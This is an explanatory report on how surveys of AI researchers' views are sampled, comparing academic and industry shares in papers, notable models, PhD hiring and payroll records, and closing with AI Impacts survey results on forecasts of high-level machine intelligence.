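# Where AI researchers work, and how sampling affects surveys of their views

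## Who counts as an AI researcher, and how surveys choose whom to ask

AI researchers are people who do research on artificial intelligence or machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Many work in academia, which here means universities and, in some studies, public research institutes. Many others work in industry, meaning for-profit companies, from start-ups to the frontier laboratories (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others) that train the most capable general-purpose models. The rest work for governments and non-profit organisations.

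There is no register of AI researchers, because they don't need a licence to work as doctors do. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers from a list built from published papers, since no ready list existed. Any estimate of the split between academia and industry therefore depends on who is counted as an AI researcher, and can change substantially with that choice.

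The split between academics and company staff matters because newspapers and policy documents quote surveys of expert opinion as the view of "AI researchers" on how fast the technology will advance or how dangerous it is. If the two groups answer some questions differently, a survey with mostly academic respondents will mostly reflect academic opinion on those questions. Their answers might differ because company staff may see unreleased models, and their pay may depend on how well those models sell. Evidence is needed to establish whether the answers do differ, and on which questions.

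### The same ten people, counted several ways

Take an invented group of ten people who all work on machine learning in one city:

- three doctoral students, each with a recent conference paper
- a professor who publishes and also spends one day a week at a technology company
- two company researchers who publish
- three company engineers who develop and test new models but publish nothing
- a scientist at a public research institute, who publishes

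If we count the institute scientist as an academic and classify the professor by their main job, five of the ten work in industry. The table shows the industry share under other rules.

| Who counts as an AI researcher | People counted | Industry share, professor as academic | Industry share, professor as industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 | 50% | 60% |
| Only people with a recent paper | 7 | 29% | 43% |
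| Everyone except doctoral students | 7 | 71% | 86% |
| Only people with a recent paper, without doctoral students | 4 | 50% | 75% |

The industry share ranges from 29% to 86% depending on how the same seven people, in the same jobs, are counted. How the institute scientist is classified matters less. Putting government in its own category lowers the academic share but doesn't change the industry share, though dropping the scientist would raise the lowest industry share from two out of seven to two out of six.

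Real studies differ on the same points. Most require a paper, but the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) was open to anyone with either one peer-reviewed paper or a year of postgraduate experience in a machine-learning role, so some of the three engineers would qualify. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) describes a survey that recruited through mailing lists and asked participants whether they considered themselves AI researchers, now or in the past, which an engineer could honestly answer either way.

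Doctoral students are numerous enough to matter. For *The Elephant in the Room*, Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023) looked up the CVs of authors at a leading 2022 conference on language processing, and 37% of those they analysed were students. Studies classify institutes and non-profits differently. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, group both with universities as "non-industry", while *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) groups government institutes with academia but puts non-profits in a separate class.

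Counting papers instead of people changes the answer again, because both of those studies assign a paper to industry if even one author has a company affiliation. Suppose the seven people who publish wrote three papers. One company researcher wrote a paper with two of the students, the other company researcher wrote one with the third student, and the professor wrote one with the institute scientist. Two of the three papers would count as industry papers, although only two of the seven authors work mainly in industry. If the professor listed the company as a second affiliation, all three papers would count as industry papers.

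### The terms that survey researchers use

The *target population* is all the people a survey is meant to describe, for example everyone in the world who does AI research this year. The *sampling frame* is the list from which the surveyors choose whom to invite. The American Association for Public Opinion Research uses the same definition in *Reassessing Survey Methods* (2023). A typical frame for AI researchers is everyone who published at one year's machine-learning conferences. Kolenikov (2016), in *Post-stratification or non-response adjustment?*, points out that a frame can also be a method of finding people where no list exists, such as dialing random telephone numbers. Random dialing works for the general public, but it would take a great many wasted calls to reach a group as small and scattered as AI researchers.

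Groves and Couper write in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse* that a survey works only if its frame includes the full target population. *Coverage error* is the distortion that results when the frame and the population don't match. For example, a frame of paper authors leaves out the three engineers above, which makes industry look smaller than it is. The University of Michigan's glossary entry *Coverage error* lists other mismatches. The frame may include people who don't belong, such as a biologist who once ran a standard model on some data. It may list one person twice, under a university address and a company address. One entry may also stand for two people if a database merges authors who share a name.

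The *response rate* is the share of invited people who answer. AAPOR's *Standard Definitions* (2023) gives six versions, which differ in how they treat partial answers and people whose eligibility is unknown. Suppose a team emails 1,000 conference authors, 80 finish the questionnaire, 20 answer part of it and 300 emails bounce. The strictest version gives 80 out of 1,000, or 8%. The most generous version adds the partial answers and drops the bounced addresses, giving 100 out of 700, or 14%. AAPOR accepts the second figure only where it is valid to assume that none of the 300 was eligible, and it asks authors to always state which version they used.

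*Nonresponse bias* is the distortion that arises when people who answer a survey differ from people who do not, as would happen if company staff ignored the invitation more often than professors did and also held different opinions. AAPOR warns that the response rate alone cannot show how much of this bias a survey has, or whether it has any. Measuring it requires information about the people who did not respond. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, compared respondents with non-respondents by workplace, among other things. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about machine consciousness, took a different precaution. Its invitations to researchers said only that the topic was related to AI, so people with strong feelings about consciousness had less chance to select themselves.

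*Weighting* means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches known shares of the population. If company staff were 40% of all AI researchers but only 20% of respondents, each company answer would count double and every other answer would count as three-quarters of one. Kolenikov distinguishes two procedures by the information they need. Post-stratification, the procedure in this example, needs the true population totals, which nobody has for AI researchers, so any such weight rests on an estimate. Nonresponse adjustment needs facts about everyone on the original invitation list, including those who didn't respond. A team that knew every invited author's employer could do this, but it would only restore the balance of the list and would still miss engineers who were never on it.

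### From a population to a percentage

The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London is a good one to follow from beginning to end because they published the numbers for most stages.

One team surveyed AI researchers about the technology's risks and benefits, using a list of researchers drawn from arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers, often before peer review. The team collected 43,325 papers submitted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories (artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language) and identified 165,226 authors. They chose arXiv over a journal database because people in firms and the public sector use it too. The list still misses company staff whose employers keep their research private, and academics who publish only in journals and post nothing online. It also includes scientists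 from other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI, most of whom presumably work in universities.

The team then emailed 99,516 of the authors, chosen at random. Random selection doesn't favour any kind of workplace, but outdated email addresses might. An author whose only paper dated from early 2020 could have changed employers long before the survey opened in June 2024. Students who had graduated and company researchers who had moved to a rival may never have seen the invitation.

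Over the next month, with two reminders and no payment, 7,595 people started the questionnaire and 5,318 finished it. The team kept only finished questionnaires with a ticked consent form, which left 4,260. Both academics and company staff may lack the time or interest to respond. Company staff may also have rules about what they can tell outsiders, and some will find it safer not to reply.

The reported response rate of 7.6% is the number of people who started the survey divided by the number invited. Finished questionnaires come to 5.3% of invitations, and analysed ones to 4.3%. All three figures are correct, but a reader comparing the 7.6% with another survey's response rate needs to know how that rate was calculated.

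A published percentage from this survey is thus a share of at most 4,260 people, roughly one for every 39 authors on the list. Some questions had fewer respondents; 3,765 named the country they work in. The authors describe their method as purposive, convenience sampling and assume some self-selection. The University of Michigan glossary defines a convenience sample as people who are easy to use for the purpose, whether or not they represent the population. The paper's summary of where respondents work groups universities with research organisations, and industry with government, so it doesn't give a separate figure for industry.

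### Two employers, old addresses and unpublished work

AI researchers can be hard to classify by workplace because some professors also hold company posts. If a questionnaire allows only one answer for workplace, two professors in the same position may answer differently. Abdalla and colleagues avoided this by recording current company affiliations separately from job titles. They still caution that the line between university and industry is "not black and white", since a company may fund a whole department in which no individual researcher has a company post or grant.

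It is hard to say how common such double posts are in AI. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a 2021 analysis by Hottenrott, Rose and Lawson of 22 million scientific articles, in which no more than 4.6% of authors with several affiliations, across disciplines, combined a university with a company. That figure covers all of science rather than AI alone, and more than a fifth of the affiliations were of unknown type. It also leaves out any second job that an author didn't list on the paper.

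Affiliations also go out of date. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) classes each author by the affiliation they held when they wrote the paper, which is right for a study of papers but a poor guide to where the person works now. The time between publication and contact varies a good deal between surveys. Zhang and colleagues first wrote to authors in September 2019, nine and fourteen months after the two conferences from which they drew their sample. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, the team contacted authors with 2022 papers in May 2024. In the University College London survey, the oldest papers were more than four years old.

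*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) reconstructs authors' careers from the affiliations on 786,118 papers. Such a record captures a move only if the person publishes again from the new job. A doctoral student who joins a company and never writes another paper remains an academic in the data. If more people move from universities to companies than the other way, the record will overstate the share of researchers in academia.

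The same job changes also cause email addresses to stop working. AAPOR notes that email addresses may change more often than postal ones, and that no postal worker is there to interpret a misspelled one. Colleagues rarely open email sent to someone who has left, so the sender may never learn that nobody read it. Abdalla and colleagues emailed the 701 authors in their study to offer them a chance to withdraw, using addresses that software had extracted from the papers, and 94 messages bounced. After the team corrected errors and searched for alternative addresses, only 11 still failed. Such repairs are much less feasible for a mailing of 100,000. Students leave when they graduate and company staff leave when they change firms, so it isn't obvious whether surveys lose more academics or more industry researchers this way.

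Research that companies never publish is the hardest of these problems because better addresses and weighting can't fix it. O'Donovan and colleagues expect the problem to grow, since companies have reasons to keep their work secret and do a rising share of AI research. Loosening the definition of "AI researcher" is not enough either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* admitted people with no papers, but most of the 1,090 people invited were authors from a single conference. The rest were about 100 doctoral students, people from an AI safety fellowship and roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts. An engineer in the invented city who met the definition would still not have been invited unless they belonged to one of those smaller groups.

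## What papers and models show about the split between universities and companies

Universities write most AI papers, and companies build most of the best-known AI models. In 2024 academia produced 68.1% of AI publications and industry 11.5%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics about the field. The same report covers 95 "notable" models from 2025, using a database from the research group Epoch AI. Of these, 87 came from industry, five from joint teams, one from academia and two from other kinds of organisation. These figures don't count people, but they matter for surveys because many survey teams use papers to find researchers to contact.

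### How industry's share grew

The best-known account of industry's growth is a 2023 paper in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, which Eastwood summarised for MIT's business school in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*. Academia and industry did roughly equal amounts of AI research until the early 2000s. By the time of the paper, companies produced 96% of each year's largest models, measured by parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They also accounted for 91% of leading benchmarks, and company co-authorship of papers had nearly doubled since 2000.

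Ahmed and his co-authors attribute the change mainly to companies' computing power and data, which also help them hire. Industry models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. In 2021, US government agencies outside the Department of Defense gave universities $1.5 billion for AI research, about what Google spent on its DeepMind laboratory alone in 2019.

Industry's share of notable AI models rose from 60% in 2023 to nearly 90% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), and reached 91.6% in 2025. Its share of papers at several leading conferences, however, peaked around 2020 and then fell.

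### All AI publications

The 11.5% figure draws on the broadest set of publications of any figure in this section. Stanford HAI took about 258,000 English-language publications from OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work, and used software to pick out the ones about AI. About a quarter of them were conference papers. The rest included journal articles, books and preprints from many fields and countries, and a hospital's paper on reading X-rays could count as much as a paper on a new training method.

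Government institutions account for another 12.4% and non-profits for 4.6%. A study that grouped government with academia, as some do, would report an academic share of about 81% from the same data. Industry's share was about a quarter in the United States and 18% in China.

These shares leave out publications with no known affiliation, and there may be many. In 2024, 39% of publications had no identifiable country, mostly because the database lacked the authors' institutions. If company and university papers lack this information at different rates, the 11.5% is off by an unknown amount.

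In an older count, industry's share is even smaller. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) lists the dataset that Färber and Tampakis used in 2024: 72,000 purely academic AI papers, 3,800 joint papers and 1,500 from companies alone. Companies therefore contributed to about 7% of the papers.

### One paper, three industry shares

Conference counts usually give industry a much larger share, partly because companies favour these conferences and partly because of the rule for counting papers whose authors have different affiliations. For example, a paper might have five authors, with three at a university, one at a company, and one with a post at both.

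| Counting rule | Industry's part | Industry share |
|---|---|---|
| Count the whole paper as industry if any author has a company affiliation | 1 paper of 1 | 100% |
| Count the authors who have a company affiliation | 2 authors of 5 | 40% |
| Give each author a fifth of the credit, and split the fifth author's part between the two employers | 0.2 + 0.1 | 30% |

The any-author rule, which counts a paper as industry work if at least one author works for a company, gives the highest industry share. If 10% of all authors worked for companies and teams formed at random, 27% of three-author papers and 41% of five-author papers would include a company author. Industry would therefore seem to grow as teams got bigger, even if the mix of authors stayed the same.

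Teams don't form at random, so the real effect is smaller. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, compared the actual share of joint papers among AI preprints with the share expected if teams of the same sizes mixed at random. The actual share was well below the expected share in all the major subfields they checked.

Counting papers can give a much larger share for industry than counting authors. *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (Kotseruba, Papagelis and Tsotsos, 2021) covers 14,686 papers from five leading conferences on computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. In 2019, more than 40% of the papers had at least one company author, but only 17% of authors worked solely for companies, and another 9% had both company and academic affiliations. Taking the 40% as the share of vision researchers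 in industry would therefore overstate that share by at least half. Team size probably contributed to the gap, since the average number of authors on an academic paper rose from three in 2010 to 4.5 in 2019.

### Papers at leading conferences

Few conference papers come from companies alone. The table uses the any-author rule for its last column.

| Papers | Companies only | At least one company author |
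|---|---|---|
| Language processing, 2000–2024 (Bosten and Kleinberg) | 2.7% | 27.7% |
| Computer vision, 2010–2019 (Kotseruba and colleagues) | 3.7% | 26.9% |
| AI preprints on arXiv with known affiliations, 2025 (Maganur and Kejriwal) | 9.1% | 35.4% |

Bosten and Kleinberg found company authors on more than a third of the papers at EMNLP, one of the main language-processing conferences, and on far fewer workshop papers. Company staff would therefore make up a larger share of a survey sample drawn from EMNLP authors than of one drawn from workshop authors.

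The main general machine learning conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and early counts of company involvement in them were rough. Kotseruba and colleagues collected several informal counts, in which 20–25% of ICML papers had a company author in 2017, 45% of ICML papers did in 2018, and 22% of ICML and NeurIPS papers combined did in 2019. The people counting probably identified companies in different ways, since industry is unlikely to have doubled its presence and then halved it in two years.

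A more systematic count covers 10,772 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and the vision conference CVPR between 2015 and 2019. It is based on a search of the top of each paper for the names of well-known universities and companies, so a start-up missing from the list of names would not be counted as a company. About 63% of the papers were purely academic and 7% came from companies alone. The share of joint papers rose by 3.8 percentage points a year and the purely academic share fell by 3.7, while the company-only share hardly changed. Industry thus grew at these conferences almost entirely through work with universities. Around a fifth of the purely academic papers also mentioned a company in their acknowledgements, for example for funding, which a count of affiliations would miss.

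The growth then stopped. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, used author affiliations from 20,549 papers at two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. The share of papers written jointly by universities and companies was flat from 2010 to 2017, rose until 2020 or 2021, and was lower in 2022 and 2023. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, found a similar pattern in 56,800 papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI. The share with a company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen since, in data that run to 2024. Both studies include AAAI and IJCAI, so they are not fully independent.

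Companies could have published more papers every year even as they lost share to universities, because the total at the five conferences grew from about 1,200 papers in 2014 to about 12,000 in 2024.

The share of arXiv preprints with a company author shows no clear fall. Among papers with known affiliations, it went from 38% in 2021 to 35% in 2025. But more than a third of the 2025 papers had no usable affiliation, so Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 such papers by hand for each year and assigned the rest in the same proportions. With that correction, the share is about 36% in both years. The small sample alone leaves a margin of error of about five percentage points on the 2025 figure, so the share could have risen or fallen modestly.

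### Highly cited papers

Stanford HAI identified the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year from 2021 to 2024, and academia also produced more of them than any other sector in every year. Industry produced 17 in 2021 and 19 in 2022, but only 6 in 2024.

The six papers are from companies alone, because joint papers are counted separately. Google had authors on seven of the 2024 papers, so at least one of those must be a joint paper. The 2024 list may also change as citations accumulate. A fall from 19 to six is large for a list of 100, but it is weak evidence that company research has become less influential.

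A paper with a company affiliation tends to have more citations. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* reports this as a main finding of *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, a study of conference papers. Universities can still have most of the top 100 papers because they write many more papers. It is hard to tell whether companies make research better or hire people whose work was already popular.

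Prominent authors are more likely than others to have company ties. Kotseruba and colleagues ranked vision researchers by how central they were in the network of co-authors. In 2019, nearly 60% of the top 100 had an industry affiliation, compared with about 26% of all authors. The share among the top 100 had been 20% in 2010. A survey of prominent authors could therefore include more than twice the share of industry researchers as a survey of all authors.

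### Notable models

Epoch AI's database covers more than 3,700 models. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026) charts the notable ones, using data updated on November 26, 2026. It classifies a model as industry if its authors work in the private sector, as academia if they work at universities or other academic institutions, and as a collaboration if at least 30% of the authors come from each side. An August 2026 version of the page also divided collaborations into industry-leaning and academia-leaning, and specified that the categories refer to authors' primary affiliations.

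Suppose the five-author paper above introduced a notable model. If the fifth author's main job is at the university, 20% of the authors are from industry, and the model counts as academic. If that job is at the company, the figure is 40%, and the model counts as a collaboration. By the same rule, a model by four company researchers and one professor counts as industry, so some of the 87 industry models from 2025 may have had academic co-authors.

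The definition of "notable" also favours companies. Epoch AI includes a model if it meets any one of several tests:

- more than 5,000 citations
- more than a million monthly users
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- the best performance yet on a recognised task
- historical significance, or comparable importance in the judgement of Epoch's staff

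Few universities can afford to meet the cost test, and the threshold rises with the cost of the most expensive model so far. If that model had cost $500 million to train, the threshold would be $5 million. Few universities run a product with a million users either. The citation test is easier for them to meet, but a paper rarely collects 5,000 citations within a year. A new academic model will usually have to qualify through its performance.

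The count for 2025 may change because Stanford HAI used a copy of the database from February 12, 2026, and Epoch continually adds both new and older models. Epoch tries to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. Later additions might raise academia's count above one, but they would have to be very numerous to threaten industry's lead.

### Why the two records differ

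A few people with modest computing power can write a useful paper, and universities have many doctoral students, who need papers to build a career. Building a leading general-purpose model takes a large team, a lot of data and more computing power than most universities can buy. A company can recover the cost by selling access to the model.

Thompson also told Eastwood that AI research is harder to divide between universities and companies than drug research. Universities can identify promising drugs at reasonable cost and leave the expensive clinical trials to companies, but a new version of ChatGPT has to build on the whole of the existing model, which belongs to a company.

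Counts of papers or models can't be converted into counts of researchers. Suppose a university group of ten people writes ten papers in a year, and a company team of 300 builds one model and publishes nothing. All the papers are then academic and all the models are from industry, while 97% of the people work in industry. If the company split its team in three and released three models, the number of people would stay the same. Model production is also concentrated in a few companies, with OpenAI, Google and Alibaba making 42 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Industry's 91.6% share of those models is therefore very weak evidence of where most AI researchers work.

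### What company secrecy does to a list of authors

Companies have become less open about their most advanced models. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only four with code that anyone may use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the size of the training data or the training time for several of the models that took the most computing power.

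Companies can withhold these details without publishing fewer papers. On arXiv, the number of AI preprints known to come from companies alone rose from 729 in 2021 to 2,594 in 2025, and industry as a whole is still publishing more each year. But most companies are not frontier laboratories, so the few that are could stop publishing their main work without much effect on the total. Growing secrecy could explain the fall in industry's share at the main conferences, but so could rapid growth in academic papers.

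A survey that samples published researchers depends on how many people in each sector publish at all. Suppose a field has 6,000 academics and 4,000 company researchers, and that 80% of the academics and half of the company researchers publish in a given year. A list of that year's authors would have 4,800 academics and 2,000 company researchers, so industry would make up 29% of the list and 40% of the field. If companies then tightened their rules and only a quarter of their researchers published, industry's share of the list would drop to 17%. A survey repeated with the new list might show a shift in researchers' views that came entirely from the companies' rules, even though nobody had changed jobs.

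Some survey designs would make the imbalance worse. Yamauchi and Katsurai found that about 80% of joint papers have an academic as first author. A survey sent only to first authors, rather than to every author, would therefore miss most of the company researchers on those papers.

Secrecy also changes which company researchers are on the list. The 1,000 who still publish in the invented field would tend to work for companies that are open about their research, or on topics that competitors can't easily exploit. They might see the risks of AI differently from colleagues who train the largest models. Weighting industry back up to 40% would count each of their answers about 2.3 times, but it wouldn't correct for this difference.

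## What hiring and career records show

Job records give a direct count of people, which papers and models can't. The main source on new researchers is the Taulbee Survey, in which the Computing Research Association asks computing departments in the United States and Canada every year where their latest PhD graduates went.

### Where new AI PhDs go

*Taulbee Survey 2024* (Siek and Batten, 2025) counts 545 people who earned a PhD in AI or machine learning between July 2023 and June 2024. Of these, 308 went into industry, 160 into academia and 10 into government. Another 19 were self-employed, unemployed or doing something else, and the departments didn't know the outcomes of the remaining 48. Industry therefore took 62% of the graduates with a known outcome, academia 32% and government 2%. Even if none of the 48 went into industry, its share of all 545 would be 57%.

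At least 62 of the 308 people in industry took jobs that don't involve research. In academia, 68 of the 160 were postdocs, who hold temporary posts and will have to choose an employer again within a few years. Only 44 had tenure-track jobs, which can lead to a permanent professorship.

The 9% of new AI PhDs with an unknown destination is probably an underestimate. Departments also reported 545 graduates (coincidentally the same as the number known to be in AI) without giving a specialty, and for 406 of them the job was unknown too. AI accounts for 30% of the graduates whose specialty is known. If the same is true of the others, departments don't know where about 24% of new AI PhDs went.

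Stanford HAI charts the same survey's data back to 2010 for AI PhDs who took jobs in the United States or Canada. The percentages below are out of the graduates who went into one of the three sectors.

| Year | Graduates | Industry | Academia | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 154 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| 2015 | 123 | 63% | 34% | 3% |
| 2020 | 219 | 70% | 28% | 2% |
| 2022 | 362 | 77% | 22% | 1% |
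| 2023 | 388 | 72% | 27% | 2% |
| 2024 | 442 | 65% | 33% | 2% |

Stanford HAI also gives a figure of 62.75% for industry in 2024, which includes self-employed, unemployed and other graduates in the total.

Companies hired about as many new AI PhDs in 2024 as in 2022 (288 against 280), while the number going into academia rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI argues that this challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities, but the change may not have lasted. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, whose job figures are for all of computing, found that among 63 departments that reported every year, industry's share of US graduates with known jobs fell from 63% in 2022 to 55% in 2024, then rose to 61% in 2025. Across all the US departments that replied, 62% of 2025 graduates with known jobs went into industry, 32% into academia and 3% into government, while 28% of all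 graduates were unaccounted for.

The share of departments that replied fell from 80% in 1995 to 50% in 2024. It rose to 62% in 2025, but only because the association invited 226 departments instead of 314. The number of replies fell from 157 to 141.

The US government also surveys new doctorate holders directly, and more than 90% of them respond, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). Of the 2024 computer science graduates with a definite job, 66% were going into industry, 28% into academia and 2% into government. These figures come from *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans by sex*, a table from the National Science Foundation's statistics centre (NCSES).

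However, these percentages leave out postdocs, who made up 22% of the graduates; another 55% had other definite jobs. If every postdoc was at a university, including them would cut industry's share from 66% to about 48%. The Taulbee figure for all 2023–24 computing PhDs, which includes postdocs, is 54%. Part of the difference may come from the 21% of graduates who were still looking for work or further study when the government surveyed them, since some presumably joined companies later.

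### Flow and stock

These percentages all describe a *flow*, the people who enter the workforce in one year, but a survey of AI researchers is normally meant to describe a *stock*, everyone working in the field when it is run. The makeup of the two groups can differ for a long time.

Suppose a field has 6,000 academics and 2,000 company researchers. Each year 500 people graduate, of whom 325 (65%) join companies and 175 stay in academia. Each year 5% of each group retires. After one year there are 5,875 academics and 2,225 company researchers, so industry's share has risen from 25% to 27%. After ten years it is 43%. Companies don't employ a majority until the seventeenth year, even though most graduates have joined them from the start.

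The result also depends on how many people change sector later in their careers, so the number of graduates entering each sector isn't enough to calculate how many researchers work there. If another 2% of the academics left for companies each year, industry would have its majority in nine years.

### Career moves traced through papers

Jurowetzki and colleagues tried to measure those moves in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, using the affiliations that authors list on their papers. For each year, they assigned every author to the institution listed on most of that person's papers, so that a summer internship wouldn't look like a career change. They treated an institution as non-industry if its name matched a list of academic and government terms.

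Their data contained almost 1.2 million authors, a number they considered implausible. They kept only the people they could follow for at least five years and who had still been publishing in 2015 or later, which left 60,701. Of these, 89% had always been in academia and 3% had always been in industry. The other 8% had started in academia and later spent at least a year mainly in industry. That 8% is a share over people's whole observed careers, not an annual rate, and it includes people who went back to a university.

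Researchers early in their careers were more likely to move, as were men and people whose work was highly cited. Among people with similar citations, those who published more papers were less likely to move. Researchers working on deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI, were about 76% more likely than others to move in a given year, after adjustment for seniority, gender, field and date. The difference shrank to about 19% after further adjustment for citations, number of papers and co-author networks, so much of it seems to come from deep learning researchers being better cited and better connected. University prestige also mattered, with a quarter of moves from the five top-ranked universities being to companies.

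The team studied the question again in 2025 in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, which covers 143,000 researchers, according to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a review of research on innovation. Moves into industry had become more common, and young, highly cited researchers at leading institutions were still the most likely to move.

The 8% figure almost certainly understates how many academics leave, because the five-year rule excludes students who publish for only a few years before joining a company.

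### Payroll records in the United States

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, avoided this problem by linking authors to the US Census Bureau's records of jobs and earnings, which continue whether or not a person publishes. They followed 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. They counted a person as an AI researcher, starting from their first paper, if that person had published more in AI and adjacent topics than in any other field.

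By this measure, 68% of AI researchers in the United States worked in industry in 2019, up from 48% in 2001. This is the best estimate for any country of the share working in industry at a given time, and it is far higher than estimates based on publications. Even if everyone in Jurowetzki and colleagues' sample who moved to industry had stayed there, only 11% of the sample would work in industry.

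The difference comes largely from how little company researchers publish. Industry produced 32% of AI papers in 2019, according to Akcigit and colleagues' data. If the 68% of researchers who worked in industry wrote those papers, academics wrote about four and a half times as many papers per person.

Academics also publish less after they move to industry. The team compared those who left for industry with academics of the same age and field who changed universities. Three years later, those in industry were 30 percentage points less likely to publish in a given year, and they wrote about 65% fewer papers.

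The share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from about 2.2% around 2010 to 3.4% by 2021. Among those under 40, it rose from 4.4% to 6.6%. Around 70% of those who left remained in industry over the next five years. After 2017, the increase in the rate among younger researchers came entirely from moves to large, long-established companies.

There are several reasons to think that 68% is too high for industry in the usual sense of for-profit companies:

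- "Industry" here means every employer outside higher education, so it includes hospitals and non-profit institutes. Academics over 45 who left often went into health care.
- Some doctoral students live on stipends that don't appear in payroll records, which makes academia look smaller.
- Someone who wrote one AI paper as a student and now does unrelated programming would probably still count as an AI researcher.

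However, the figure is seven years old, and the hiring that followed the release of ChatGPT in 2022 may have raised industry's share since then.

The median AI researcher was about 37 in industry and 42 in academia, and women made up 23% of industry researchers and 29% of academic researchers. If company respondents answer a survey differently from professors, age or gender may explain some of the difference.

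### Online profiles

Professional profiles cover more countries than US payroll records do. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) matched authors from 89 computer science conferences to the education and job histories that people post on the largest online professional network. Their final sample was about 150,000 people, out of almost 900,000 author names. Only about a third of all the authors had published at an AI conference, so the study covers computer scientists in general.

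Three years after their PhD, 61% of 2005 graduates worked in academia, compared with 47% of 2020 graduates. The share at six large technology companies (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) rose from 5% to 11%, while the share in tenure-track posts fell from 26% to 15%. These are still flow figures, but they are more informative than figures on first jobs because many postdocs have moved on after three years.

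Miserocchi and colleagues also tested whether having a conference paper accepted causes people to change employer. The ICLR conference publishes referees' scores even for papers it rejects, so the team compared accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar scores and careers, leaving out anyone already at one of the six companies. Acceptance raised the chance of working at one of those companies by 3 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. This matters for surveys that draw their invitations from conference papers, because having a paper accepted makes a person more likely to have moved from the address printed on it.

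The largest count comes from the think tank interface, which tracks more than 1.6 million technical AI professionals worldwide, almost 40 times the number of researchers in the US payroll study. The wider geography explains some of the difference, but the main reason is probably the broader definition, since a technical professional may build or maintain AI systems without doing any research. The 1.6 million is therefore a poor estimate of the number of AI researchers.

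### People the records miss

All the studies that start with papers omit company staff who have never published. The payroll and profile studies do track people who wrote one paper as students and then spent ten years at a frontier laboratory, whom a list of recent authors would miss. Trackers based on job titles can include staff who have never published, but they also include many people who don't do research.

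Coverage outside North America and Europe is poor. The Taulbee figures cover the United States and Canada, and the payroll figures cover only the United States. In the profile study, 45% of the authors had lived or worked in the United States, while China accounted for no more than 6%. Because data were limited, interface left out China's domestic workforce. Chinese researchers write a large share of the world's AI papers, and companies account for a smaller part of AI publications there than in the United States. Applying the American figure of 68% to the whole world would be a guess, and probably an overestimate.

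People with two jobs can be counted in different sectors depending on the record. Take a professor who earns $150,000 from a university and $200,000 from a company, and who lists the university first on every paper. Akcigit and colleagues classify people by their highest-paid job, so they would put this professor in industry. Jurowetzki and colleagues would put the professor in academia, and the profile study would use whichever job the professor's profile presented as the main one. Second jobs became more common among academic AI researchers after 2017, and payroll records undercount them because they miss consulting fees, which US companies report on a different tax form.

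## The AI Impacts surveys of conference authors

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, led by Katja Grace. The team emails people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. US payroll records show that company researchers publish much less than academics, so they make up a smaller share of such a list than of the field.

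AI Impacts has run the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly the same questions each time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 editions in detail. Grace also answered critics of the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that year.

### Four editions

Much of the press coverage concerns a forecast for *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate group of respondents forecasts the *full automation of labour*, when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions are about what will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

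| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors invited | NeurIPS and ICML | Half of the 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | All reachable 2022 authors at six venues |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance that HLMI turns out extremely good | 20% | 10% | 10% |
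| Median chance that HLMI turns out extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

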